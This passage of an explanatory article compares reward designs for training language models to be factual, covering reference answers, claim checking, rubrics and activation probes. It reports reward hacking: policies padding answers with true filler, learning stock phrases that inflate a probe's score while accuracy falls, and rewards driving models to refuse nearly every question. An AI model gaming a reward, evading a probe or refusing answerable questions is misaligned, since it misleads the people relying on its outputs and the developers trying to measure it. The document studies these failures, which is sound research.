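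Most of the overall gain comes from the first training stage, but the gain on knowledge is mainly due to adding the reference. Training InternLM3-8B only to imitate the references left its knowledge score unchanged at 60.9.

Someone must write or generate a reference for every training prompt, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge is expensive. Their early tests suggest that a reference from another prompt with similar reasoning may also work. That could help with mathematics, but an answer about another treaty would not show what happens to this one in 2048. Even a correct reference offers only partial protection, because a judge can still reward features such as headings, as one did on HotpotQA questions.

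### Checking each claim

A second design splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and labels each as supported or not. The simplest score is precision, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. FactGRPO, one of several training methods built on this idea, uses S/(1 + T) as the main term of its reward.

Answer C contains two claims: that the ban comes from the Madrid Protocol, which is true, and that it expires in 2048, which is false. B contains only the true claim that the ban continues. With reliable evidence, the scores are:

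| Answer | Claims | Supported | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C plus four true claims about Antarctica | 6 | 5 | 0.71 |

The check correctly ranks C below B. But a policy could pad C with four facts, such as that twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty and that they signed it in Washington. The padded C then scores higher than even A, although it still answers the question wrongly.

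The result also depends on what the search finds. The Protocol's text contradicts C, but a search could instead return one of the many pages that say the ban lasts until 2048. The checker would then mark C's false claim as supported.

### A comparison of five factuality methods

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five methods that use rewards or preference labels based on factual accuracy:

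| Method | What its training favors |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with a larger share of supported claims |
| FactAlign | Answers with many supported claims, and individual supported sentences |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and supported reasoning |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model seems not to know |

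FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers labeled before training. The other three score answers that the policy writes during training.

The researchers first repeated each method in its original set-up. They found some gains but could not fully reproduce any method's published results. FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. When the researchers retrained FLAME, its biographies scored 2.6 points higher on factual precision than those from standard preference training, while the published gain was 5.6 points.

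They then applied all five methods to the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The short-answer tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The long-answer tests were about 500 requests for a person's biography and about 250 other requests for factual information. A program called VeriScore extracted the claims from long answers and checked each against ten web search results. The results on short answers and biographies were:

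| Model | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Claims supported | Claims supported and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
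| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Only two methods significantly beat the original model on any of the four tests. FAITH had a higher share of supported, relevant claims, but only because it usually answered in a few words. FactGRPO improved a combined measure of precision and detail on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, with irrelevant claims removed. On SimpleQA, however, it attempted far more questions than the original model, and the share of wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%.

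The reward itself had little effect in these runs. Most of the methods first train the model to imitate example answers, and that stage accounts for nearly all of the large losses on TruthfulQA. Training with the reward then changed accuracy on the short-answer tests by no more than 0.7 percentage points. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and trained each method only once. The comparison shows that the published gains are hard to obtain under a common test, but it is weaker evidence of what these rewards would do over a longer run.

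### Irrelevant claims and refusals

Amatya and colleagues use the term filler for claims that are true but don't address the question. For each method that produced long biographies, they found filler in about two-fifths of them. FactGRPO's reward tended to be higher for answers with more filler. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model responded that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93. For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and received 0.84.

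These examples show that the loophole exists, but they don't show that training taught the policy to use it. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1, so the original model already wrote a lot of filler. The program that labeled claims as irrelevant was also too strict. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and among the irrelevant labels on which they agreed, they confirmed only 55%.

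Other rewards in the comparison favored format or brevity. FactGRPO's reward gives −1 to any answer without the expected layout, so every other method's long answers received that score regardless of their accuracy. FAITH learned from very short example answers, and its reward model could accept a fragment of the correct answer. The average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3.

KnowRL's reward can make refusing the best policy. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt is worth

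2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average. This is less than 1 whenever p is below two-thirds, so a model that is 60% sure does better by refusing.

In four of the training runs, refusals rose to between 97% and 100%. They stayed near 0.2% when the researchers used the lower learning rate from the original paper and first trained the model on example answers. The reported accuracy of KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that figure counts only the questions the model answered. It refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

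The evidence source mattered more than the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long biographies, and their ranking changed. The checker counts a true claim as false if it retrieves no evidence for it. In the hand-checked sample, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, again counting only claims on which the two researchers agreed.

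Claims are easier to check when the source comes with the question. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about a supplied passage. When the final answer was correct, each sentence of the reasoning earned 1 point if the passage supported it and lost 1 if not. When a sentence failed the check, the model also had to try again from the last sentence that passed. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers supported by the passage rose from 66% to 80%, and the average accuracy score rose from 45 to 62. Training on the final answer alone raised the share of supported answers to 77% but lowered the accuracy score to 39.

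For the question about 2048, the passage would be the text of Articles 7 and 25. C contradicts both, so a competent checker should catch the error, but someone must first know which articles to supply.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric lists points that a good answer should cover, and an LLM judge marks which ones an answer includes. Whether this exposes C's error depends on how the points are worded. The point "Names the Madrid Protocol" gives credit to C but not B, so the reward again favors keywords over accuracy. A false answer can just as easily satisfy "Mentions the Antarctic Treaty." The point "States that the ban has no expiry date" gives credit to B but not C.

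In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics as rewards for long factual answers. For each of 4,000 training prompts, two language models wrote rubrics and a third merged them, marking each point as required or optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it has covered them all, up to 0.2 more for optional ones.

The researchers compared this reward with one that gives 1 point if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. They also tried combining the two:

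reward = 0.5 × (1 if no sentence fails the check) + 0.4 × rubric score + 0.1 × relevance

Applied to the Antarctica answers, without the relevance term, these rewards give:

| Required points in the rubric | Rubric alone: A, B, C | Combined reward: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Protocol | 0.80, 0, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.50, 0.32 |
| States that the ban has no expiry date | 0.80, 0.80, 0 | 0.82, 0.82, 0 |
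| Both | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.66, 0.16 |

With the rubric alone, C beats B if the name is the only required point, and ties with B if both points are required. The combined reward puts B ahead in all three cases if the factual check works. Making the name optional is safer than requiring it, because C then gets no credit for the name unless it also states that the ban has no expiry date.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in training. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests:

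| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claims | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Factual check only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Training with the factual check made the model's answers shorter, while training with the rubric made them longer. The drop to 9.7% doesn't mean that individual claims became less reliable, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent, the original model's figures would imply that roughly 9% of its claims were wrong. At that rate, only 3% of answers with 36 claims would be free of errors. The combined reward seems to have made claims more reliable, since 27.3% of its answers were free of errors, compared with the 9% expected at the same rate.

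None of these rewards gave the model knowledge it lacked. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers were fully supported before training, and fewer than 1% after training with any of the rewards.

Automatically written rubrics can make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges rubrics that a model had generated from the question alone. On the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, a judge built on Qwen3-8B was 52.2% accurate without a rubric and 43.1% accurate with one from a model trained to write rubrics. The accuracy of a stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 69.1% to 65.0% when it used rubrics it had written itself.

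The researchers examined failures across all parts of the benchmark. The most common problem, in 34% of cases, was that the rubric left out something important. In another 24%, its criteria were too rigid or did not fit the answers. A model that sees only the question has no information about which errors the answers will contain. It might easily write a criterion that requires "the relevant treaty" and none about what happens in 2048, even though the dispute is entirely about that.

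Yue and colleagues got better results by replacing the separate rubrics with one reusable set of instructions for each kind of task. They developed the instructions from 100 examples with known correct choices. Accuracy on factual questions rose to 64.3% for the Qwen3-8B judge and 84.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so the instructions may partly describe how the benchmark's false answers differ from its true ones.

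### Reading the model's own activations

The fourth design uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a claim is false. The model may encode that a claim is doubtful and still write it, and a probe could turn that information into a reward.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this method on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in Gemma's long answers as true or false. They then trained four probes on Gemma's hidden states:

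1. The first finds the words that make a factual claim.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. When that probability is high, the policy must keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. The third probe scores withdrawals.
4. The fourth scores corrections.

The last two probes supply the training reward. Gemma itself judges whether the correction or withdrawal is readable and on topic, and the reward multiplies these judgments by the probe's score.

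For answer C, the first probe should pick out "expires in 2048". If Gemma's hidden states mark this claim as doubtful, the second probe flags it, and the policy can earn points by changing it to "has no end date". If Gemma learned the myth during pretraining, the claim will probably resemble a true one, and the second probe will miss it.

The full system reduced false claims by 58% on test questions. The trained policy accounted for 10 points of that reduction without probes checking its answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections and withdrawals into the text as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the corrected claims themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that untrained Gemma achieved about 25 of those 35 points when it received the same checks.

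The training therefore accounts for only part of the headline improvement, partly because the reward scored only corrections and withdrawals, not the original answers. Still, the trained policy made nearly as many claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. On the trained policy's answers, the probes caught 56% of the false claims, and 42% of those were still handled badly. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic errors in its fact-checking would affect both.

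### When a probe becomes the target

A probe can also fail badly as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program could check every answer.

Their probe scored a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 98% of the time. Using it to pick the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when they used its score as the training reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

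The policy had learned phrases that usually accompanied correct solutions, such as "Let me analyze this step by step". The researchers counted seven kinds of stock phrase. In solutions from a model trained with the checking program's verdict as its reward, these phrases modestly predicted correctness. After the second run with the probe as the reward, every solution contained at least three kinds, and their number barely predicted correctness. The probe had learned cues in the wording of its training examples, just as a reward model can learn to favor a treaty's name.

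Goodfire attributes its better result partly to running the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so the policy can influence them only through its text. The students also used a separate copy, but they updated it from the latest policy in each round. Freezing the copy may help, but a stock phrase in the text can still raise a probe's score. The two studies also differ in model size, task and reward, so they don't show which difference mattered. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to evade their probes with further training.

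The students made their probe safer to use by multiplying its score by the result of the exact check, so a wrong solution could earn at most a tenth of a point. Accuracy no longer collapsed and ended at about the same level as with the exact check alone. But this method requires a program that can identify correct answers, and no such program exists for free-form prose about Antarctica.

### Comparing the four designs

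| Design | What developers must supply | When C gets through | New loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A correct answer to each prompt | The reference repeats the myth, or similar wording outweighs the error | Copying the reference's wording |
| Claim checking | Evidence for each claim | The evidence repeats the myth, or true padding outweighs the error | True but irrelevant claims, or very short answers |
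| Rubric | A list of points for each prompt | No point concerns what happens in 2048 | Covering every point with unsupported claims |
| Probe | Labeled examples for training the probe | The model has encoded the myth as true | Phrases that usually accompany true claims |

Probes are by far the cheapest to run. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Most of the cost of references and rubrics comes before training begins. After that, a single model can score each answer in one pass. POLAR also needs an expensive first training stage, which used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, but developers can reuse the result.

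Claim checking has the widest coverage because it can look up facts that neither the policy nor the reward model has learned. A probe can also score answers to new questions, but it can use only what the model already encodes. References and rubrics must be prepared separately for each prompt, which is practical for a fixed training set but less so for questions that users ask later.

The designs also treat refusals differently. "I don't know" contains no unsupported claims, so a reward that only penalizes such claims can give it full marks. Wang and colleagues saw one model's answers shrink within a few training steps under such a reward, and added a penalty for very short answers. FactGRPO's formula counts supported claims, so a refusal gets 0, but this also encourages padding. A rubric gives a refusal no credit unless admitting uncertainty is one of its criteria. Goodfire's probes reward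 withdrawing a claim, so the developers adjusted the reward to encourage about 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals.

Combining designs can close some of these loopholes. Under Wang and colleagues' combined reward, the padded version of C fails the factual check because it contains one false sentence, however many true ones surround it. If the rubric requires a statement that the ban has no expiry date, the padded answer also scores nothing on the rubric, so its total can be at most the 0.1 available for relevance. A refusal would pass the factual check and score 0.5, still well below B's 0.82.
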